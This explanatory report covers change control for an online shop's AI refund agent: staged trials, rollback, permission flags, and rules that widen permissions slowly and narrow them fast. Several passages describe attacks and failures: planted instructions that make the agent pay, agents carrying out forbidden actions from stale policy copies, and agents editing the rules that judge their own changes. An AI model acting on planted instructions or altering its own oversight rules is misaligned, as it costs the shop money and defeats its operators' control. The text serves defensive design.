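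Offline tests also miss problems that appear only in real use. In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested upgrades to simulated robots, first in a sandbox and then in shadow mode, where the new version runs beside the old one without controlling the robot. Shadow mode revealed 40% of the faults, all of which the sandbox had missed. Because the robots were simulated, the share may be quite different for a support agent.

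### Trying the change on real customers

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* sets out four states for a change to an agent:

1. Candidate: the team freezes the proposed version.
2. Audit-passed: it has passed offline tests on fresh cases and every mandatory check, such as limits on tool permissions.
3. Canary: it runs live within set limits.
4. Committed: it has met criteria that the team wrote down before the canary, and becomes the normal version.

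The agent must not change itself during the canary, or the version on trial is no longer the one that passed the tests.

A team can limit a trial by customer, tool, number of tool calls, running time or budget, as well as by share of traffic. A budget is especially useful for the shop because it caps the loss whatever goes wrong. The trial could allow at most $500 in payouts without approval, then go back to "ask" for every request.

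For agents that change records or trigger external processes, the paper suggests that shadow mode or a trial with human approval may be more suitable than live execution. The shop's agent already works with human approval, so every approved or refused refund is a test result. The author hasn't tried the scheme on a real agent.

To judge whether the trial went well, the shop might want a language model to grade the refunds. The paper's one experiment, a statistical simulation, shows how this can fail. Each simulated campaign tested ten changes, some good and some slightly harmful. The harmful ones lowered the true score by 0.10, but a grader that was too generous by 0.25 made them appear to raise it by 0.15. Without a correction, at least one harmful change passed the test in 2,997 of 3,000 campaigns. When the test also measured the grader's error against a trusted grader, no harmful change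 passed.

The correction needs a lot of data. With 5,000 graded cases and another 5,000 to measure the grader's error, the corrected test accepted only 53% to 76% of the good changes. The shop would need at least 20 days to collect 10,000 refund requests.

Large companies run live trials of support agents. Nubank gives a new version to 1–5% of traffic and monitors satisfaction, errors, the share of customers who need a person, and the share who solve their problem without one. It widened the powers of its card-delivery agent in steps, trying ten variants that each started at 1% of traffic. The earliest could only search help articles or pass the customer to a person. Later variants could look up deliveries, and eventually one could reissue a card by itself.

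LinkedIn sets its agent's tool use through configuration. A new version must still pass offline checks and a staged rollout, and the system can return to the previous version. LinkedIn tries new ways of working in new, low-traffic parts of its support service before using them in busy ones.

Neither company tested a permission by itself. Nubank's variants changed instructions along with tools, so we can't tell how much of the 29-point rise in self-service between the old agent and the best new one came from permission to reissue cards. Gupta and colleagues don't say how many bad versions the 1% stage caught.

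How the shop assigns customers to groups matters more when money is involved. LinkedIn kept each person in the same group throughout a two-week test so that repeat visits wouldn't blur the comparison. The shop has a further reason to do this. If it assigned each conversation at random, with 1% set to "allow", a customer who had been refused could keep opening new chats and would have about a 50% chance of reaching the "allow" group within 70 of them. Assigning customers by a hash of their account number, as in the checkout example, would prevent this.

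### Refunds and emails that a rollback can't recall

Restoring the "ask" setting after a bad trial wouldn't recover refunds already paid. For such cases, *Evidence-Governed Adoption* calls for compensating actions, which are separate steps that repair the damage after the config is restored.

| What the agent did | After the shop restores the old setting | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| Paid a wrong refund | The customer keeps the money | Ask for it back, or write it off |
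| Sent a wrong email | The customer has read it | Send a correction, and perhaps honour the promise |
| Looked up the wrong customer's order | The details may already be in a chat | Tell the person affected |

The shop can best repair the agent's mistakes if it builds a way to do so before the trial. If the payment service held each refund made without approval for 24 hours, staff could cancel the ones still waiting when they rolled back the change. Customers would wait a day longer, but the agent would still save the approvers' time.

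Nubank's engineers also built the tools so that every action is safe to call twice, because a model may repeat a call if the first one times out. For example, the shop's agent could attach the same reference number to both attempts, and the payment service would ignore the second. The shop needs this protection before it changes the setting from "ask" to "allow", because there will no longer be a person reviewing the refunds who might notice two identical ones.

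Even restoring a system's own state can fail. In Qin and colleagues' simulations, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of the cases where an upgraded robot began to misbehave.

### Thirty days or fourteen hours

The shop has about 208 conversations every half hour. If it copied the first stage of MobileConfig's canary, which covers 0.5% of users for 30 minutes, the trial would include about one conversation and probably no refund request.

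A fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in about 3,000 conversations, by the same formula as for phone apps. How long that takes depends on how many conversations get the new setting. It takes much longer if the fault occurs once in 1,000 refund requests instead, because the shop gets only 500 of those a day.

| Share of conversations on "allow" | Wait for a fault in 1 of 1,000 conversations | Wait for a fault in 1 of 1,000 refund requests |
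|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 days | 600 days |
| 5% | 6 days | 120 days |
| 50% | about 14 hours | 12 days |

Finding a rare fault loses the shop about as much money in a small trial as in a large one. On average, 3,000 refund requests will include three bad refunds of $50 each, a loss of $150, whether the requests arrive over 12 days in a 50% trial or 600 days in a 1% trial. The small trial limits losses from common faults. If the agent paid every refund to the wrong account, a 1% trial would lose at most $250 a day and a 50% trial up to $12,500. So the shop could start at 1% for a few days to rule out gross failures, then move to 50% to look for rare ones.

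Somebody has to recognise the fault when it appears. At 1%, the agent would pay about five refunds a day, and a person could check them all in five minutes. At 50%, checking all 250 would take more than four hours a day, half the time the shop hoped to save.

The formula also assumes that faults occur at random, which isn't true of attacks. Someone who finds a sentence that makes the agent pay will use it repeatedly and may tell other people, so a month without an attack is weak evidence that the next will be safe. Before customers can use the agent, the shop can test it with planted instructions and a fake payment service. Hagverdiyev's small models followed planted instructions in 9% to 38% of cases when their permissions were broad. A weakness that common would show up within about 30 attempts.

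## Should agent permission changes follow the code path or a faster one?

A one-word edit to the shop's agent takes seconds, but a 1% trial needs about 30 days to find a fault that occurs once in 1,000 conversations. The shop can't test every edit for that long, and some edits are meant to stop a loss already under way. Some writers on agents would still put every change through the same process as code. Others would put permissions into feature flags, let changes that narrow permissions go through faster than those that widen them, or sort changes by how much damage they could do. Hardly anyone has measured these schemes on working agents, so the best evidence still comes from ordinary configuration.

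### The same path for everything

According to Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, most changes in an agent's behaviour come from outside the team that runs it. A provider retires a model or a policy owner revises a rule, and the agent acts differently even though its code is the same. Song therefore wants every release to have a manifest, a list of the exact versions of the prompts, model, tool definitions and rules that go live together. Changing any of them would count as a new release, which the team would test first and could undo by restoring the whole previous list.

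The shop would benefit from this because its permissions and its prompt depend on each other. When it moves refunds from "ask" to "allow", it also has to rewrite the instruction that tells the agent a person reviews every refund. If the trial goes badly and somebody restores only the permission setting, a person will review refunds again, but the agent's instructions will still say that nobody does.

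Song judges a release one scenario at a time, because an average can hide the failure that matters. In the paper's example, a new version lifts overall accuracy from 86% to 91% but does 4% worse at rules such as not leaking personal data. A safety scenario passes only if the agent gets it right in every one of several runs. The number of runs needs to be large, because an agent that pays a wrong refund once in 100 runs would pass ten runs in a row 90% of the time. The shop would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the fault.

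Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose something similar for banks. Each agent's description is kept in version control, and any commit to it triggers an automatic scan, an entry in a central inventory and a set of tests. An agent that hasn't passed the tests can't run outside development. The riskiest agents are tested with planted instructions, extreme values for every tool and at least 500 sampled runs, while the least risky only have their outputs checked. So far the scheme exists only as a simulation of 17 agents, in which one agent's failure blocked the six that depended on it and left the other ten running.

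*Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents*, a survey of 355 papers by Ge, Feng and colleagues (2026), also treats agents as software. One example is Anthropic's research agent, which could be halfway through a long task when an update arrives. Anthropic therefore keeps the old and new versions running side by side and moves traffic across gradually. This works well for releasing a better prompt but poorly for revoking a permission, because agents in the middle of a task would keep the permission until they finished. Ge and colleagues also found that this literature has many controlled evaluations and much less evidence from real engineering work.

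The main drawback of a single careful path is that people go around it. A developer who must wait a day to change the team's shared Claude Code rules can press "don't ask again" and loosen their local rules immediately. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, reports that GovTech, the agency that builds the country's digital government services, had to make its own controls easier to use. After the first phase of its rollout of coding agents, GovTech let users run them in a sandbox that needs fewer approvals. It also dropped a requirement for complicated containers on developers' machines.

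Both designs, though, keep a quick way to stop an agent outside the full release process. In Song's worked example, a flag switches off automatic publishing when monitoring finds a breach. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's, the inventory can withdraw an agent's approved status with no person involved. Both insist only that an agent gains nothing without a full release, which is much easier to defend than a single path for every change.

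### Permissions as feature flags

Most of the people who argue for putting permissions in feature flags also sell feature flags. *How to Build Agent Tool Permission Gates with Feature Flags*, for example, is a tutorial from the vendor FeatBit. It relies on the company's own product documents and reports no measurements, but the argument deserves an answer on its merits.

For FeatBit, the permission is the feature and the agent's sessions are the audience. The code for issuing refunds is already live, so the remaining decision is who gets it, which is what flags are for. A flag can open a tool to 1% of customers and close it again without touching anything else, whereas rolling back a whole manifest would also undo every other change in that release. The suggested order for a new tool is:

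1. Log what the agent would have done, without doing it.
2. Let employees use the tools that only read data.
3. Let the agent write drafts for a person to finish.
4. Allow outside effects, such as sending an email, with a person's approval.
5. Allow the agent to act alone, for one tool and one group of users.

Throughout, staff keep a "denylist" that can turn off one tool during an incident.

This is a sensible way to widen an agent's permissions, and close to what Nubank did with its card-delivery agent. Its weakness is that one person could move the agent to the next step alone. FeatBit's checklist includes an owner, a log and a clean-up date for each flag, but not a second person's approval for edits to the flag. Without that approval, flags are a routine fast path, and the big outages at CrowdStrike, Google and Cloudflare all started with changes made through such a path.

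Defaults also matter. In the tutorial's sample code, a program that can't read any of its flags denies every tool, which is the safe choice. But if it fails to read only the denylist, it treats the list as empty, so a refund tool that staff had switched off because of fraud would come back on by itself.

Facebook combined flags with a pipeline by sending changes to Gatekeeper's flags through Configerator's review and canary testing. A flag determines which customers a change reaches, but a team still has to decide how much checking an edit to the flag itself should get.

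### Two signatures to widen, one decision to narrow

In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) bases the choice between the code path and a faster one on the direction of the change. The book, by an IBM France engineer, proposes a design for large organisations and reports no measurements. Goujon doubts that the usual change advisory board can handle rules that govern agents, because such a rule takes effect live and changes the behaviour of every agent it covers.

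A change that widens an agent's permissions, such as raising a ceiling or adding a type of action, needs approval in advance. One person drafts it, and the holders of two other roles must both sign. Either of those two can narrow permissions alone. The narrowing applies immediately, colleagues hear about it afterwards, and then it goes through the ordinary process. Whoever makes it can't write a new rule and has to use a control that the signed policy already provides, such as lowering a ceiling.

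Goujon's reason is that refusing an action by default creates no new security risk. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, reach the same asymmetry from a different problem, which is that agents change after a user has authorised them. They pick up new tools, save new memories and move on to new phases of a task. In their model, the user fixes an outer limit at the start. Within it, the agent's active permissions may shrink at any time but may grow only when stated evidence supports it:

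```
active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ outer limit
```

The symbol ∩ means "whatever is in both". The shop might set an outer limit of $50 a refund, let the agent pay up to $10 without approval at first, and raise that to $20 after a good month. The agent could never pay more than $50 a refund, however good its record, unless a person set a new limit. Zhang and Zhang require this outer limit because the agent helps to produce its own record. They prove that the agent can't exceed the limit as long as a monitor outside its control sees every action and judges each one's effects correctly. They haven't tested the model on real agents.

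Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, audited 22 AI systems that help engineers run online services. Fourteen only gave advice, six could investigate but not change anything, and two could make changes within tight restrictions. Neither of those two had been through a live comparison that measured recovery and harm, which Zhao and colleagues consider the only test that establishes a result. If widening changes strictly required that test, no agent in the audit would have been allowed to change anything. The shop could still meet this standard by running a small trial on real customers, with a control group and a cap on payouts.

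One problem with letting narrowing changes through at once is that agents may not notice them. An agent often reads its permissions at the start of a task and then works from that copy. *Deny Without Disabling* (2026) compared ways of handling a changed policy, with 240 trials of each. Agents that relied on the old copy carried out a forbidden action in 120 of their 240 trials. Agents that reread the policy and proposed their action again carried out only one forbidden action and completed all 120 actions that the new policy allowed. A further check on the policy's version blocked forbidden actions but could also hold back permitted ones.

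*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) puts the check at the moment an action takes effect. In the shop, the payment service would look up the current setting before each payment instead of relying on the agent's information about it.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can also do harm. Off switches failed at Meta and Cloudflare because they put programs into states nobody had tried. Turning refunds off leaves honest customers without their money, and going back to "ask" sends 500 requests a day to staff who may have moved to other work. Goujon's restriction to controls that already exist helps because the shop can practise using them. The safest narrowing returns the agent to a state the shop ran last week. A narrowing that nobody has ever used should get at least a short trial.

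Undoing a change that narrowed an agent's permissions widens them again, so it needs the same signatures as any other widening change. Suppose the shop restricts the agent's power to issue refunds, complaints rise, and a health check automatically restores the old setting. The agent has then regained that power without anyone's signature. A pipeline that rolls back bad changes automatically should pause for a person's approval when the rollback would widen a permission.

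### Let a program work out the direction

If narrowing permissions is quick and widening them is slow, every author has a reason to describe an edit as narrowing. Some will also mislabel edits by accident, because an edit's wording doesn't reliably show whether it narrows or widens permissions. Deleting a "deny" rule, for example, removes a line but lets the agent do more.

*AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that make payments, has the system classify each policy change. Raising the budget or broadening the scope falls in the strictest group, which requires the owner to confirm with a face or fingerprint scan. So does clearing the list of approved payees, presumably because an empty list would let the agent pay anyone. Adding a payee or extending an expiry date needs only an ordinary confirmation.

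Editing a label can change permissions. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) examines agents that draft organisations' data-sharing rules for a person to approve. In a test of 90 single edits to such drafts, 75 changed what somebody was allowed or obliged to do. These included all six edits that changed only a classification, which an approver could easily mistake for a mere description.

For the shop, the calculation is simple enough to run on every commit. It ranks the three settings from strictest to loosest and compares the old and new decision for each kind of request:

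```
deny < ask < allow

for each kind of request:
    if new decision is looser than old:
        treat the whole edit as widening
otherwise:
    treat it as narrowing
```

Suppose an engineer changes `issue_refund` from "ask" to "allow" and cuts the ceiling from $50 to $20 in the same commit. The engineer could truthfully write "Lower refund ceiling by 60%" as the commit message without mentioning the permission change.

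| Refund requested | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $20 | ask | allow |
| $20.01 to $50 | ask | deny |
| Over $50 | deny | deny |

The edit widens the first row and narrows the second. Zhang and Zhang call such a change "incomparable" and require the same evidence as for an expansion. The shop's program does too, because one looser row is enough to require that evidence. The engineer could also split the edit in two, so that the cut to $20 goes out immediately and the rest waits.

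The calculation can still misjudge a change because it compares settings, not consequences. Cutting off order lookups, for example, counts as narrowing even though it makes unapproved refunds riskier. Agenra also found the reverse, a widened permission that stopped an agent from finishing its task. So the shop needs validators for dangerous combinations on the fast path too.

### Sorting changes by risk

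Sorting permission changes by whether they narrow or widen access doesn't account for their size. Cloudflare's killswitch was a narrowing change that went to the whole network, while a widening change that lets five employees try a new tool can hurt only a few people. Sorting by risk accounts for how many customers a change reaches, whether the company can undo its effects, and whether somebody has approved that type of change before.

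FeatBit sorts tools by what they can do, from those that only read data to those that delete data or move money. Goujon expects banks to set thresholds by amount and reversibility. An agent would handle small, reversible actions alone, staff would check medium-sized ones afterwards and approve large ones beforehand, and some actions would be prohibited. ITIL's standard, normal and emergency classes apply the same idea to changes.

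Risk ratings are only as reliable as the information behind them. The Royal Bank of Canada's questionnaire missed most of the changes that later caused major incidents. CrowdStrike's July update looked like a type of change that had worked four times before. A rating should come from facts that a program can read, such as the tool involved, the share of customers affected and whether the edit expands or restricts permissions.

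Narayanan and Nagaraj offer a useful scale for one of those facts, the agent's autonomy. It runs from 1, where a person approves every action, to 5, where nobody reviews individual actions. At 3, a person reviews the logs every day. Narayanan and Nagaraj also prove that, under their formula, adding more tools can't by itself push an agent into a higher risk class. This makes the other inputs, such as the possible harm, more important. The business owner sets the value for possible harm, and a risk officer countersigns it.

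The shop's one-word edit moves refunds from 1 to 5 in a single step. If somebody also checked a sample of each day's refunds, they would be closer to 3.

### What four hours of checking costs

Skipping checks makes sense when waiting costs more than the checks are likely to save. As a hypothetical example, suppose the full pipeline takes four hours, and an unchecked change has a 2% chance of causing a $20,000 failure that the pipeline would catch. Skipping the pipeline then has an expected cost of $400, so it makes sense if the four-hour delay would cost more than that.

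In one case, the agent already pays refunds without approval and is making ten wrong ones an hour, at $50 each. The fix is to put refunds back on "ask". In the other, the shop wants to remove the approval requirement, and staff approve about 83 more refunds by hand during the delay. The table uses $2 per approval, which is a high estimate, since a minute of staff time at $24 an hour costs 40 cents.

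| | Fix: "allow" to "ask" | New freedom: "ask" to "allow" |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of waiting one hour | $500 | about $42 |
| Cost of waiting four hours | $2,000 | about $167 |
| Expected loss without checks | $400 | $400 |
| Longest wait worth paying for | 48 minutes | 9.6 hours |

The shop should send the fix through the faster path and the new permission through the code path. The fix should take the code path too only if it has more than a 10% chance of causing the $20,000 failure. An off switch that has never been tested might carry that much risk.

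The fix can still go through some checks. A ten-minute trial would cost $83 in wrong refunds, so it is worth running if it would catch more than about a fifth of the failures. The trial would probably catch a crash.

The $20,000 is the weakest number. If the permission change went wrong and the agent paid $50 to everyone who asked, the shop would lose up to $25,000 a day until somebody noticed. If that took three days, the expected loss would rise to $1,500 and the shop could justify waiting 36 hours. A realistic check would also miss some failures. If the pipeline caught only half, the longest waits in the table would fall to 24 minutes and 4.8 hours.

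During the 12 days that a 50% trial needs to find a rare fault, half of the customers already have the new setting, so the shop gets half of the savings. On these figures alone, it could never justify holding back the whole change for that long.

A change that widens an agent's permissions can also be urgent. If a storm delayed thousands of parcels and refund requests rose tenfold, four hours of approvals would cost about $1,667 and keep customers waiting for their money. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026), a theoretical paper on who may authorise decisions for others, accepts a lower bar for approval in an emergency. The record should then include what was relaxed, why, when the exception ends and who authorised it afterwards.

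The end date is especially useful for emergency permissions. Unlike an emergency block on refunds, an emergency permission should expire by itself, because it falls back to a stricter setting.

### Five changes to the shop's agent

Direction and risk work better together than either does alone. A program can work out the direction first, and the size and reversibility of the effects then determine how much checking a widening change needs. Here is how the shop might sort five edits:

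| Change | Path | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds go from "allow" back to "ask" while someone is exploiting the agent | Emergency: automatic checks and a log entry first, a colleague's review the same day | Each hour loses money, and the shop has run on "ask" before |
| A script lowers the ceiling from $50 to $30 during a wave of fraud | Pre-approved: automatic checks and a ten-minute trial, nobody signs | A person approved the script and its limits in advance, and staff can still pay larger refunds |
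| The ceiling rises from $50 to $75, and a person still approves each refund | Normal: one colleague's review, then a short trial | It widens the limit, but somebody sees every payment before it leaves |
| The agent may pay up to $20 without approval, and the ceiling falls from $50 to $20 | Full: two signatures, a replay of old requests, then a trial with a daily budget | It widens and narrows at once, and the shop can't easily recover the money |
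| The agent may no longer look up orders, while refunds are on "allow" | Rejected, unless the same edit puts refunds back on "ask" | It looks like a narrowing change, but the agent would pay for orders it can't see |

The ten-minute trial in the second row checks that the payment service still runs with the new value. It would include only a handful of refund requests, too few to show whether $30 is the right ceiling.

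The change in the fourth row takes the most work, but it is probably the best of the five for the shop. Based on the earlier replay figures, it would leave the shop about $100 a day better off. That saving would continue all year, which justifies two signatures and a few days of trial. If the $20 limit works well, the shop could also pre-approve any future limit below $20, and the program could check that condition without a meeting.

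None of this works if the agent, or another agent in the same repository, can edit the rules that sort the changes. Goujon keeps the policies in a repository where agents have no write access. Song adds that a program that improves an agent may never change the criteria by which it is judged. The shop therefore needs to use the two-signature path for every edit to the file containing the rule "treat the whole edit as widening", including edits that look like corrections.

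### What official guidance asks for

In the United States, guidance on change control for agents is still mostly a plan. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency, keeps a large catalogue of security controls called SP 800-53. It is preparing "overlays", which adapt the catalogue to a particular kind of system. According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, two of the five proposed overlays cover agents, one for single agents and one for groups. (The project had "AI" in its name until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it to follow an executive order that replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage.)

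NIST aimed to publish the first draft overlay for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. By late October 2026, the project page listed a concept paper and an outline for predictive AI, such as systems that screen job applications, but no draft for agents. A separate NIST blog series covers agent identity and authorisation. Its second post, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared in October 2026.

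The reasoning behind the overlays is clearer than their contents. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* explains that existing controls can manage the risks of AI systems with methods "similar to those required for any type of software". This leans towards treating an agent's settings like any other configuration, though organisations may change individual controls to suit their own risks. The overlays are optional for companies, which can adopt whichever suggestions they like.

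*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, lists ten voluntary practices for incidents in which an agent goes beyond what its operator allowed. One is to shut down the undesired activity, and another is to verify and strengthen containment before letting the agent resume. This matches Goujon's proposal to narrow permissions quickly and widen them slowly. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test very capable agents, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy them.

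Singapore has gone further. Version 1.5 of its framework, published on 20 May 2026 after feedback from more than 60 companies, added a section on change management. IMDA suggests that organisations define what triggers a review, such as a new model, a modified tool, odd behaviour or a new regulation. They should then sort changes by risk:

- Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, may get a lighter review.
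- Material changes, such as a new model or an adjustment to the agent's autonomy, may need a full governance review.
- Critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may need an immediate new risk assessment.

The shop's move from "ask" to "allow" changes the agent's autonomy, so it would probably get the full review. The first category is more doubtful. The line Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt to limit the length of its answers was a refinement, and it made the agent worse. A company following this part of the framework should run the same automatic tests on prompt edits as on everything else, and lighten only the human review.

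IMDA also recommends gradually widening who can use an agent, which tools it can use and which systems it can reach. GovTech did all three with two coding agents. In October 2025 it gave them only to its own employees, with no connections to outside tools and no access to critical systems. During that phase, it built central logging and tested its safeguards against attack. By May 2026 it was starting to extend the agents to developers in other agencies, with contractors to follow, and to add approved outside tools one at a time. Each step took months, which is slow for a config change.

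The framework's three categories don't distinguish between giving an agent more autonomy and taking some away. Taken literally, they would require a full governance review to change a permission from "allow" back to "ask" while the shop lost $500 an hour. The monitoring section covers part of that gap, because it suggests halting an agent after a serious alert until a person can assess it.
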